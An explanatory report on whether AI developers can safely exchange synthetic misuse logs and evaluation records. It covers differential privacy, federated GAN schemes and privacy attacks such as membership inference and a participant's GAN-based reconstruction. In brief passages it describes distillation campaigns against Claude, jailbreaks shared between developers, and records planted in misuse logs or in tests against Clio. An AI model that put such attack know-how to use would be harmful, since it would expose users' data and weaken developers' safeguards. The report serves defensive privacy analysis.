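# Sharing synthetic versions of sensitive data between AI developers: differential-privacy guarantees and attack tests

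## What is shared, and the two kinds of evidence that it is safe

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a model fitted to real ones. An organisation that is not allowed to share its real records can share synthetic ones instead, hoping that the recipient will learn the general patterns in the data but nothing about any particular person or event behind them. Whether the synthetic records are safe in this sense depends on how the organisation made them, and researchers commonly argue that they are in one of two ways. Some attack their own models and report that the attacks fail. Others build in a mathematical limit, called differential privacy, on how much the output can reveal.

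*Private data sharing between decentralized users through the privGAN architecture* (Rajotte and Ng, 2020) uses the example of two banks that each want software to detect forged signatures. Each has too few forgeries to train an accurate detector, and neither may show its clients' signatures to the other. Rajotte and Ng rule out sharing the real signatures as too risky. Each bank could train a generator of artificial signatures alone and then swap the results with the other. Rajotte and Ng instead develop a method in which the banks exchange artificial signatures while their generators are still training.

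Swapping the results of separate training fails when an owner has too little data. Rajotte and Ng used images of handwritten digits in place of signatures. A generator trained on only about 5% of the images (some 3,000) produced noise, and a classifier trained on that noise did hardly better than guessing. So the banks with the least data, which most need help, are the least able to make synthetic data by themselves. When two owners trained together, they got recognisable digits even with about 4% of the images each.

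### What AI developers hold, and what they exchange now

AI developers are in a similar position. A misuse log is a developer's stored record of users' attempts to use its models for harm. It covers only attempts that reached that developer, and the most serious kinds may appear only a few times in any one log. An evaluation record is a developer's internal record of a test of its own model, with the task, what the model did and the score. Other developers' safety teams could learn from both, but so could their product teams, since a misuse log shows where the developer's safeguards are weak and an evaluation record may show what an unreleased model can do.

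Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) illustrates what such logs contain. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three other AI laboratories. The laboratories were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation, against Anthropic's terms of service. The totals are harmless to publish. Sharing the exchanges themselves would help another developer recognise the same campaign, but it could also reveal how Anthropic spots such accounts, and perhaps the conversations of ordinary customers it had flagged by mistake.

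Developers exchange some safety information, and the main public arrangement for this belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards), threats (such as likely attackers and their methods) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum has used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets on biological and cyber risks.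 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect distillation attempts, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Other channels are newer or still only planned. OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). A month earlier, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, was planning a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

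There is no public case of AI developers exchanging synthetic versions of their misuse logs or evaluation records. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief mentions synthetic data only as a permitted use of information a member receives, which the member may use to generate artificial training examples that close a known safety gap. The companies share the information itself, under confidentiality rules. According to the brief, this sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear "competitive disadvantage" or legal liability. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law let companies share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Exchanging synthetic versions is a proposal for the records that developers will not share on these terms.

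### Generators, federated training and attacks

The generators in the bank example are generative adversarial networks (GANs), each of which is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into fake records, and the discriminator scores each record, real or fake, on how likely it is to be real. Training alternates repeatedly between adjusting the discriminator so that its scores separate real from fake more sharply and adjusting the generator so that its fakes score higher. If training goes well, the fakes end up looking like the real records. The generator never receives a real record directly, but information about the real records still reaches it through the scores of the discriminator, which is trained on them.

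In federated learning, several owners train a model together while each keeps its data on its own systems. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of rounds in which the owners train on their own data, share something, usually through a central server, and continue from the combined result. They may share model parameters, synthetic records, or their models' outputs for certain inputs. A federated GAN is a GAN that several owners train this way. In Rajotte and Ng's version, the only shared part is a central discriminator, which handles fake records and no real ones.

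A company's records can still leak even if it never shares them directly. Shao and colleagues point to attacks that reconstruct private training data from a shared model, and they note that sharing information during training can expose more than ordinary training does. They distinguish a passive attacker, who follows the rules and studies the information it receives, from an active one, who alters messages to extract more. When two companies exchange information, the obvious passive attacker is the other company.

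Making the records artificial does not keep the real ones secret either, because generative models can memorise parts of their training data and may then produce near-copies of real records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly by Google researchers, calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception".

Researchers often measure this kind of leakage with membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, but learning that it was in the data can reveal something sensitive. In the bank example, an attacker may have a person's signature from a contract or a petition, and a successful attack shows which bank that person uses. With a misuse log, it would show that a developer had classified a particular conversation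 as an attempt at harm.

How well an attack works depends partly on what the attacker can access. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its parameters or, for a GAN, the scores from its discriminator. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. A company that receives one fixed file of synthetic records and cannot generate more has less information than the usual black-box attacker.

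In an attack test, developers run chosen attacks on their own system and report how often the attacks succeed. This is the evidence Rajotte and Ng offer. They ran white-box membership attacks on the discriminators, which they considered the most vulnerable parts, and the success rates were "close to random guessing". The same kind of attack did better than guessing on most of the ordinary GANs they trained for comparison.

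### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a procedure, not of a file. The procedure must include some randomness, so that running it twice on the same data can give different outputs. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are the same except for one unit of data, for example one client's signatures. Call the procedure M. It is differentially private if, for every pair of such datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

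P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P means probability, and epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) are two numbers that the designer chooses. No outcome can be much more likely with the one unit than without it, and since D and D′ can swap places, no outcome can be much less likely either. Someone who sees the output can therefore tell little about whether the unit was there. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε below one strong and anything below ten reasonable, which is a wide range because e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is one and about 22,000 when ε is ten.

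A survey technique called randomised response is one of the simplest examples of differential privacy. Suppose a bank asks its clients whether they have ever signed for someone else without permission. Each client tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the client answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the client tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

A client who has done it says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A client who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4, the chance of tails and then heads. Either client can give either answer, so a single answer doesn't prove whether the client has done it. A "yes" is three times as likely from the first client as from the second, and the reverse is true of a "no". So e^ε = 3, epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and delta is zero.

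The bank can still estimate how many clients have done it. Suppose 100 clients out of 1,000 have. On average, 75 of them will say "yes", and so will 225 of the other 900, for a total of 300. If nobody had done it, the bank would expect 250. Each client who has done it adds half a "yes" on average, so the bank doubles the excess of 50 to get 100. The coin flips give this estimate a standard error of about 27 clients, or 2.7 percentage points. With 100,000 clients, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. This loss of accuracy is usual with DP and is greatest for small datasets, which is a problem for banks whose difficulty is that they have few forgeries.

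Delta allows for a small failure of the limit that epsilon sets. A procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full exposes somebody's record every time. It still satisfies the definition with epsilon at zero and delta at 1/n, because any given record has only a 1/n chance of being published. Designers therefore usually set delta below one over the number of units in the data.

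To interpret a DP figure, one needs to know the unit it protects, which may be one record, everything from one user, or one owner's whole contribution. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a customer who talks to a banking assistant many times. Protecting each conversation separately may not be enough, because the same account number can appear in several of them and the model can memorise it from the repetition. Protection for each user covers all of that customer's conversations together.

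The strength of a guarantee also depends on how the two datasets differ. In the coin example, D and D′ contain the same clients but differ in the truth about one of them, so one record has replaced another. Many DP guarantees instead compare a dataset with and without the unit. Ponomareva and colleagues treat a guarantee for replacement as roughly twice as strong as one for addition or removal at the same epsilon, so two figures are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

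### Reuse and repeated releases

Two mathematical properties make DP practical for data that will leave the organization. One is post-processing, which means that no computation on a DP output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the real data again. To see why, let g be any calculation on the output of M, and let T be any set of results. The result of g lands in T exactly when the output of M lands in the set of outputs that g maps into T. That set is one of the sets S in the definition, so the limit already applies to it.

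An owner who trains a generator with DP can draw any number of synthetic records under the same guarantee. The recipient can filter them, train models on them and pass them on. The guarantee covers these later steps only if they don't use the real data again, a condition that is easy to break by accident. For example, an owner who deletes synthetic records that look too close to real ones has used the real data again, and the original guarantee does not cover the choice of what to delete.

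The other property is composition, which means that the privacy losses from repeated releases about the same people add up. If the bank asks the same client its question twice, with new coin flips each time, the chance of two "yes" answers is 9/16 for a client who has done it and 1/16 for one who has not. The ratio is 9, and epsilon has doubled to about 2.2. After ten rounds, epsilon is about 11 and the coin flips give very little privacy, since roughly three-quarters of a client's answers will match the truth.

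Adding up the epsilons and deltas always gives a valid upper bound on the total privacy loss, but for a long series of releases it overstates the loss. A hundred releases at an epsilon of 0.1 each add up to 10. A standard result called advanced composition gives about 5.9 for the same series, but adds 0.00001 to delta. Training a generator with DP uses the data thousands of times, so in practice designers calculate the total with specialised software.

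Epsilons add only when the releases include data about the same person. If two banks with no clients in common each release synthetic data with DP, each client is protected at the epsilon of their own bank's release. A client of both banks is in both datasets, so the two epsilons add for that client. They would also add for someone who tries the same misuse on two AI developers' models.

### The question for whoever approves the exchange

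An attack test shows that particular attackers, with particular tools and knowledge, failed. A stronger attacker might have succeeded, and the test by itself does not measure how much that attacker could learn. A DP guarantee limits how much any attacker can learn, including one who knows every other record in the dataset, has unlimited computing power and uses a method that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee is useful only if the software carries out the procedure that the designers analysed, the unit of protection matches whatever needs hiding, and epsilon is small enough to make the limit meaningful.

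DP can also make synthetic data less useful. In 2020, Rajotte and Ng decided against it, arguing that GANs with a reasonable degree of DP produced data of little use. Methods have improved a good deal since, though Ponomareva and colleagues still rank balancing usefulness and privacy as the main difficulty in the field. Someone who has to approve or refuse an exchange may therefore be offered either a useful dataset whose only evidence of safety is that attacks on it failed, or a noisier one with a proof. They need to know when failed attacks are enough, when a proof can replace them, and when an exchange needs both.

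## Deciding what must stay secret, and from whom

The same exchange can be safe against one attacker but not another. A company that receives only a finished file of synthetic records has much less information to use in an attack than one that helped train the generator. A file can also reveal how often a developer's safeguards fail, even if it reveals nothing about any individual user. Before looking at any evidence, an approver should therefore list who might attack, what each attacker can see and what each must not learn.

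### Who might attack

Depending on the scheme, an attacker may see synthetic records, the generator that made them, a central discriminator, or the updates that data owners send during training. An update is the change in a model's parameters from a round of training on one owner's real data.

Another owner in the scheme sees whatever the owners share and how it changes from round to round. If a server simply averages two owners' updates, each owner can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's update exactly. Encrypting the updates on their way to the server doesn't prevent this, because every owner still receives the combined model, as Yue, Jin and colleagues point out in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025).

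The coordinating server normally sees each owner's updates separately. Even a server that follows the rules can try to work out the records behind them, which *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes as the main privacy concern in real deployments. According to *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), such a server struggles to recover records exactly once an owner computes each update from a few dozen records. A server that sets the model's parameters to extract data can recover records much more effectively, though owners can detect some of this tampering by inspecting the model. Owners can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of their updates. If one of the companies runs the server, the approver should count it as both server and owner.

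The recipient sees the synthetic records, and also the generator if the owner shares it. Keeping the generator private or deleting it leaves less to attack, as Ponomareva and colleagues note. But a recipient in the same business may already know a lot. For example, a developer whose own logs include the same abusive user may have the exact text that a membership attack needs as its starting point.

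After publication, outsiders see the same material. No contract binds them, and nobody can call the file back when better attacks appear.

An attacker may also plant records. Anyone who can open an account with an AI developer can put text of their choice into its misuse log by holding conversations that its safeguards will flag. Planted records can make other people's records leak more. Yue and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers added mislabelled copies of the record they were looking for. The model then memorised the real one as an exception, which made membership inference easier. Researchers have also tested planted conversations against Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use its models. A DP guarantee for one user holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains, including planted records, but an attack test covers this attacker only if the testers planted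 records too.

A competitor could be an owner, a recipient and an account holder at once, so the approver also has to consider what the competitor could learn by combining these roles.

### What they must not learn

The narrowest secret is that a particular record is in the data. The record's contents are a separate secret, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct text or images without already having them. A third secret is everything that one user did, because an attacker who cannot confirm any single conversation may still learn that a certain customer spent a month asking about the same poison.

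The other two secrets belong to the data's owner. The first is that it took part at all. Banks may not mind others knowing this, but a developer that contributes to a dataset on biological misuse reveals that it has had cases of such misuse. The second is company-level facts, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a developer's safeguards. These are often the most valuable to a competitor. Record-level or user-level DP does not hide them, because they hardly depend on any one record or user.

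The table below sets the attackers against the secrets. "Known" marks what an attacker knows without attacking.

| Attacker | What it can see | A record is present | What a record contains | All that one user did | An owner took part | Company-level facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another owner | Others' synthetic records, central discriminator or combined model, in every round | | | | Known | |
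| Coordinating server | Each owner's updates, or only their sum | | | | Known | |
| Recipient of the finished data | Synthetic records, sometimes the generator | | | | Known for the sender | |
| Outsider after publication | Whatever the owners published | | | | | |
| Person who plants records | Their own records, and any output they can get | Known for their own | Known for their own | | | |

In each empty cell, the approver writes how much harm the leak would do and what protects against it: a DP guarantee with its unit and epsilon, an attack test with the access the testers had, a contract, or nothing. For a synthetic misuse log sent to one other developer, the approver might write "serious; DP per account, epsilon 4" in the recipient's cell for "all that one user did" and "serious; contract only" in the cell for company-level facts. A cell with serious harm and no protection is a reason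 to refuse the exchange or change its design.

### Attacks by a participant during training

The attacker people most easily underestimate is another data owner, because it has a legitimate place in the scheme. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that such a participant can use a GAN to learn what another participant's data look like. In the paper's setting, several participants, who all know the list of labels, train a shared classifier. The victim has images with label A, and the attacker has none.

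After each round the attacker downloads the classifier, which has learned from the victim to recognise A. The attacker uses it as a discriminator to train a generator until the classifier classifies the generator's images as A. The attacker then labels these fake images C and adds them to its own training data. In the next round the victim's software has to train the classifier to separate real A from fake C, so its update contains finer detail about A, which improves the attacker's generator.

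Hitaj and colleagues tried this with 41 participants. Forty of them each held photographs of one person's face. The attacker held none but still produced a recognisable picture of the person it targeted.

The attack also worked when the participants added noise for DP, but the protection was very weak. The guarantee covered only single records and allowed an epsilon of 10 or 100 for each parameter that a participant shared, when 10 is already the upper end of reasonable for an entire dataset. Hitaj and colleagues concede that its effect "may be questionable". When they cut epsilon to 0.01, both the attack and the training failed. They argue that a better implementation would not help if it still protected records one at a time, because the generator makes a new picture that resembles all of the victim's photographs, and hiding any one photograph does not hide the face. They think a guarantee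 for each user or device would stop the attack, but they did not test one.

The attack is limited to producing typical examples of a label. These reveal a lot when everything under the label looks alike, as with photographs of one face, but less when the label covers varied records, such as "customers with a loan".

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Tabular Data*, asked what an attacker could still learn in that case. Their attacker tried to learn the distribution of each column, such as income or age, among customers with a certain label, rather than recover individual rows. They also made the attack harder to notice by giving the fake records a label that was already in use. Hitaj and colleagues had added an extra label to the shared model for theirs.

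In the first experiment, two simulated finance companies trained a model on a dataset of 5,000 bank customers to predict who had taken a personal loan. The attacker held half of the dataset, but only 1% of the customers in its half were borrowers. From those few, the attacker would have estimated borrowers' incomes at roughly 50 to 150, in the dataset's units. After 1,000 rounds, the attacker's generator gave a range of about 100 to 200, close to the true range.

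The second experiment used 10,000 credit-card applicants and three companies. The attacker had no records of government employees, but its generator correctly showed that most of them were married. It gave 64% of them secondary education and 34% higher education, compared with the real figures of 58% and 39%. Its sex ratio was far off, at 0.84 men for every woman instead of about 0.3.

The attack recovers mainly the columns that matter to the model's predictions, but it can recover those with surprising accuracy. For borrowers' age and income, the attacker's fake data was closer to the real data than the output of two GANs that Wu and colleagues trained directly on the real records. The shared model's accuracy stayed above 97% throughout, so the other companies would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The attacker learned the profile of a rival's borrowers, which is a fact about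 the company, without any customer's record leaking. Two AI developers training a joint misuse classifier would face a similar risk if one had many cases of a kind that the other had never seen.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a later attack by Huang and Xiang that went further, reconstructing medical images that resembled those of other participants. In another later attack, Yue and colleagues tried to recover the actual training images. Their attacker subtracts one round's shared model from the next to get the combined update, then searches for images that would have produced it. The attacker also sends harmful updates to slow the training, because a poorly trained model leaks more.

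With ten participants and small images of digits and clothing, this gave better reconstructions than listening passively. But the most damaging updates cut the digit classifier's accuracy from 81% to 48%, which the other companies would surely notice. A bigger worry for an approver is that the noise honest participants added for DP sometimes helped the attacker in the first 20 rounds, because it also slowed the training. The DP limit still caps what can leak in such a run, but it does not guarantee that a run with noise leaks less than one without.

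All these attacks require the attacker to take part in training. An owner who trains a generator alone and hands over a finished file does not face them. Researchers still take the threat seriously. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that participants run a GAN to reconstruct each other's data.

### The unit of protection

The face experiment shows that a guarantee can hold and still protect the wrong thing. An approver should therefore compare the unit that any DP guarantee protects with the secrets in the table.

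NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "event-level privacy" in its glossary for protection of a single record. Some guarantees cover more than one record but less than all of a user's data, such as everything the user did in a month. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting the whole user or a larger unit wherever practical. They also recommend documenting any compromise and releasing that documentation with the data.

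In practice, "user" nearly always means "account". Someone with two accounts gets weaker protection than stated, for example an epsilon of 2 instead of 1. A conversation may also concern people who have no account. If five users harass the same person, that person's name appears in five users' data, and a per-user guarantee protects it less than if only one user had written it. The owner of an email dataset can protect both senders and recipients by assigning each message to all of them. This is much harder for a misuse log, because nobody has listed the people mentioned.

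The largest unit is an owner's whole contribution. Protecting it would hide company-level facts and could hide whether the owner took part, but DP works by hiding one unit among many. Ponomareva and colleagues say that the best current methods, such as fine-tuning a language model with DP, typically need at least tens of thousands of units. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so enough noise to hide any one of them would leave little worth sharing.

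### From one conversation to a whole account

Suppose a developer guarantees an epsilon of 0.5 for each conversation, which sounds strong, and one account in the log has 20 conversations. A property called group privacy determines how much protection the account as a whole gets.

Let D₀ be the log without this account, D₁ the log with one of its conversations, and so on up to D₂₀, which has all of them. Each log differs from the next by one conversation, so the guarantee applies to every step. Applying it twice gives

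P[M(D₂₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^0.5 × P[M(D₁₉) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^1 × P[M(D₁₈) ∈ S] + (1 + e^0.5) × δ

and after all 20 steps

P[M(D₂₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^10 × P[M(D₀) ∈ S] + (1 + e^0.5 + e^1 + … + e^9.5) × δ

Epsilon has grown from 0.5 to 10. If an attacker starts with even odds on whether something is in the log, and delta is ignored, the output can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 62% with an epsilon of 0.5. With an epsilon of 10, it could rise to 99.995%.

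Delta grows much faster, because every step multiplies the deltas from earlier steps by e^0.5. Here the total multiplier is about 34,000, so a delta of one in a million per conversation becomes about 0.034 for the account, a 3.4% allowance for the limit to fail. In general, for k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This matters for checking a developer's figures, because people often use a shortcut. To get a target epsilon and delta for a user with b records, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest running a record-level method with both numbers divided by b. This gives the right epsilon, but the delta is nearly right only when the target epsilon is small. For a user with 20 records, the delta that the definition guarantees is about 1.7 times the stated one at a target epsilon of 1, and about 1,700 times at a target of 10.

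These are worst-case figures, and a calculation for the specific training method can often prove a tighter bound. But abusive accounts tend to be close to the worst case. Someone trying to get past a safeguard may reword the same request repeatedly, so the records all push the generator in the same direction. An account can also contribute many records. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged around 670 exchanges per account. At an epsilon of 0.5 per exchange, the bound for an average account would be over 300, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection.

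Choosing the account as the privacy unit from the start makes more sense, because an epsilon of 1 then applies to the whole account, whether it has two conversations or 2,000.

### What it costs to cap each user's contribution

A guarantee for each account is possible only if the procedure limits how much any one account can affect the result. The simplest limit is a cap, where the owner keeps at most b conversations from each account and discards the rest before training. With a cap of one, a record-level method gives user-level protection without further changes. A higher cap keeps more varied data but needs more careful accounting, and possibly more noise. Ponomareva and colleagues mention the median number of records per user as a starting point for the cap.

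For a misuse log, the median number of conversations per account could be a poor cap. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flagged accounts have two conversations each and the other 100 have 200 each. The log then has 21,800 conversations, 92% of them from the 100 persistent accounts. Capping each account at the median of two keeps only 2,000 conversations and reduces the persistent accounts' share to 10%. A recipient who assumed the synthetic log kept the original proportions would conclude that most misuse comes from people who try once or twice and give up.

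A cap of 20 keeps 3,800 conversations, about half of them from the persistent accounts. But under the simple conversion, an epsilon of 10 per account requires an epsilon of 0.5 per conversation, which adds more noise in training. Either cap also breaks up the sequence of attempts, so the recipient may not see how an attacker changed approach after each refusal. The owner could treat an account's whole history as one long record, but most research on DP text has produced passages of only a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words).

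Some training methods limit each user's influence directly by combining the effects of that user's records at each step and scaling down the total if it is too large. For the same amount of computing, this often gives better data than capping the number of records per user, especially when users differ widely or epsilon is small. However, the owner must change how they load the data and train the model, and according to Ponomareva and colleagues, the well-known DP libraries do not yet offer this method ready-made. An approver who sees "user-level DP" from a standard library should ask what the cap was and how many records the owner discarded to meet it.

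## How federated GAN schemes share data without sharing records

In a federated GAN, the real records stay on each owner's systems, but something computed from them has to leave so that the owners can learn from one another. Some schemes share a model trained on the real records. Others share only a model trained on fake records, and their designers argue that this restriction makes the schemes private.

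### What leaves each owner

*FedGAN* (Rasouli, Sun and Rajagopal, 2020) applied ordinary federated learning to GANs. Each owner trains a generator and a discriminator on its own data and sends the parameters of both to an intermediary after every K training steps. The intermediary averages the parameters, giving more weight to owners with more data, and sends the average back. With K set to 20, five simulated owners who each held images of only two of the ten digits obtained realistic images. The owners keep their records local mainly for privacy, but Rasouli and colleagues ran no attacks and left adding privacy noise to later work.

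The discriminator is the weak point. It trains directly on real records, so an intermediary that receives its parameters has the kind of update that reconstruction attacks start from. The discriminator also tends to score its training records as more real than others, which Shao and colleagues describe as a ready-made tool for membership inference.

MD-GAN (Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola, 2018), an earlier scheme, keeps a single generator on a central server and aims to halve each owner's computing work. In every iteration, the server sends each owner two batches of fake images. The owner trains its discriminator on one batch and a batch of real images. It runs the other fake batch through the discriminator and reports how a small change to each pixel would change the score. The server combines these reports to improve the generator.

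Up to this point, only feedback on fake images leaves the owner. But a discriminator that trains for too long on one owner's images overfits: it learns those particular images instead of the general pattern. To prevent this, the owners regularly swap discriminators at random, between 100 and 1,000 times in an example with ten owners. Each owner then holds a model that was just trained on another owner's real records. If a scheme is described as having "local discriminators", an approver should ask whether they are ever sent to other owners.

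The third design began as a way for a single owner to publish synthetic data. *PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) split one dataset into parts, trained a separate GAN on each part, and added a central discriminator that predicts which generator made each fake sample. Rajotte and Ng turned this into a federated scheme by giving each part to a different owner. Members of both teams then generalised it as FELICIA, which *Reducing bias and increasing utility by federated generative modeling of medical images* (Rajotte, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested on simulated hospitals.

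| Scheme | What leaves each owner | Has it trained on real records? | Evidence of privacy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGAN | Parameters of the generator and the discriminator | Yes, the discriminator has | None |
| MD-GAN | Feedback on fake images, and the discriminator itself | Yes | None |
| Federated privGAN | Updates to the central discriminator | No, only on fakes | Attacks on the local discriminators |
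| FELICIA | Updates to the central discriminator | No, only on fakes | None |

### How privGAN trains

An ordinary GAN has a generator G and a discriminator D (which here means a network, not a dataset). Their contest has the value

V₀(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E means an average, x is a real record, z is the random input to the generator, and D(x) is the probability that the discriminator gives to x being real. The discriminator tries to make this value large by scoring real records near one and fakes near zero. The generator tries to make it small.

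PrivGAN has N such pairs, one for each part of the data, and a central discriminator Dₚ. For every fake record, Dₚ gives a probability to each of the N generators. The total value is

Σᵢ [V₀(Gᵢ, Dᵢ) + λ × Rₚ(Dₚ)], where Rₚ(Dₚ) = E[log Dₚⁱ(Gᵢ(z))]

and Dₚⁱ is the probability that Dₚ gives to the correct generator, number i. With two generators, the extra term is zero when Dₚ always recognises the source with certainty, and about −0.69 (the logarithm of one half) when it can only guess. Dₚ tries to raise the term and the generators try to lower it, so each generator has to make fakes that look real and also look as if another generator could have made them. The number λ sets how much the second aim counts. Mukherjee and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 10.

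Training starts by randomly splitting the dataset into equal parts. Dₚ then trains for 50 passes through the real records, learning which part each one belongs to. In each later pass, every generator makes fake records, and its local discriminator trains on these and on the real records in its own part. Dₚ trains on the fakes from all the generators, labelled by source. Each generator then trains to fool its local discriminator and to make Dₚ assign its fakes a randomly chosen wrong label. Dₚ stays fixed for the first 100 of these passes, because the generators have trouble converging if both discriminators improve from the start.

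Mukherjee and colleagues say the 50 passes on real records serve only to speed up training. In a federated version, however, they create a serious privacy risk, because a network that has learned which owner holds which real record can be used directly for a membership attack.

### What the theorems establish

The mathematical results assume networks that always find the best answer. Here pᵢ is the distribution of the real records in part i, and qᵢ is the distribution of the fakes from generator i. With the generators fixed, the best local discriminator assigns a record x a probability of being real equal to pᵢ(x) / (pᵢ(x) + qᵢ(x)). The best central discriminator assigns x a probability of having come from generator i equal to qᵢ(x) divided by the sum of all the q's at x.

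Putting these into the total value leaves the generators with the following quantity to minimise:

−N(log 4 + λ log N) + 2 Σᵢ JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ) + Nλ × JSD(q₁, …, q_N)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The first term is constant, so the generators do best when both divergences are zero. This happens when each generator exactly matches the distribution of its own part of the data and all the generators produce the same distribution, which is possible if all the parts are distributed identically. An ordinary GAN has the same ideal solution, so the privacy term does not reduce quality in this ideal case.

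The theorem addresses usefulness, not leakage, because it assumes unlimited data, in which no single record matters. For finite datasets, where memorising becomes possible, Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lemma that minimising the expression above amounts to bringing each generator as close as possible to its own data while keeping the divergence between the generators under a cap. A larger λ means a lower cap. When one dataset has been split at random, the parts differ only in which records happened to land in each, so a generator that memorises its records reveals which part it was trained on. The extra term penalises this and so acts as a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

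This limits memorising on average, which is much weaker than a limit for each record. Suppose two generators are identical except that one outputs an exact copy of a real record once in every 10,000 fakes. The divergence between them is about 0.000035, out of a maximum of 0.69, so the penalty is negligible. Yet a file of 100,000 fakes from the copying generator would contain that record about ten times. The cap also depends on the data, so λ alone doesn't determine the level of protection. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that privGAN doesn't give the kind of guarantee that DP gives.

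The reasoning applies less well to separate companies than to a random split. Two AI developers' misuse logs differ because the developers have different customers and safeguards, and the penalty applies to those differences as well as to memorised records. The two divergences then cannot both reach zero, so each generator has to compromise between its own data and the other's. If the same abusive user appears in both logs, both generators can memorise that user's text without revealing which log they were trained on, and the penalty does not prevent this.

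### Where it helps two banks, and where it does not

Rajotte and Ng changed the training method in one way, dropping the 50 passes on real records so that the central discriminator receives only fake ones.

They gave two simulated owners between 1% and 50% each of a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, so an owner with 1% had only 60 images of each digit. They trained a separate model for each digit so that every fake image came with a label. They then trained a classifier on 3,000 fake images and tested it on real digits that no model had seen.

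The scheme always gave owners some useful data, even the small owners whose local GANs produced only noise. The size at which an owner stopped benefiting depended on its partner. With a partner that held 25% of the images, an owner benefited if it held less than roughly 20%.

Owners with about 40% or more of the images gained no accuracy from the shared scheme. Their own GANs did as well or slightly better, and sharing made their synthetic images noisier. Rajotte and Ng argue that the noise may be a sign of privacy and that large owners benefit in that way. Still, a bank that already has plenty of forgeries would mainly be helping a competitor by joining.

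Two features of the experiment make the benefit look larger or more certain than it would be for real companies. Both owners drew their digits at random from the same collection, so their datasets differed only in size. The accuracy curves also compare the scheme with a local GAN, not with a classifier trained directly on the owner's few real images. A bank could train such a classifier on its own signatures. A few thousand real digits are normally enough for a good classifier, even though a GAN trained on them produces noise.

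### Hospitals with different patients

FELICIA addresses both points. It allows a different λ for each owner, and its experiments use owners with different kinds of data.

In one experiment, Rajotte and colleagues sorted images of one digit into two clusters by writing style and gave each of two hospitals a different cluster. Both generators then produced only digits from the border between the two styles. Each local discriminator rejected images unlike its own hospital's, and the central discriminator penalised images that revealed which hospital they came from, so only border images passed both. Coverage improved when each hospital held some images from both clusters. Two developers whose logs contain entirely different kinds of misuse could have the same problem.

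The main experiment used photographs of skin lesions. The first hospital had 300 cancerous and 300 benign images, but only 10 of the benign images showed ordinary moles. The other 290 showed benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths). The second hospital had the rest of the collection, roughly 6,800 images. The task was to give the first hospital synthetic images good enough to train a classifier that separates cancerous from benign lesions.

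Rajotte and colleagues measured success mainly by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random cancer image above a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | Real local images | Local GAN | One λ for both (privGAN settings) | Separate λs (FELICIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on moles | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy on benign keratosis | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
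| Accuracy on melanoma | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy on basal cell carcinoma | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

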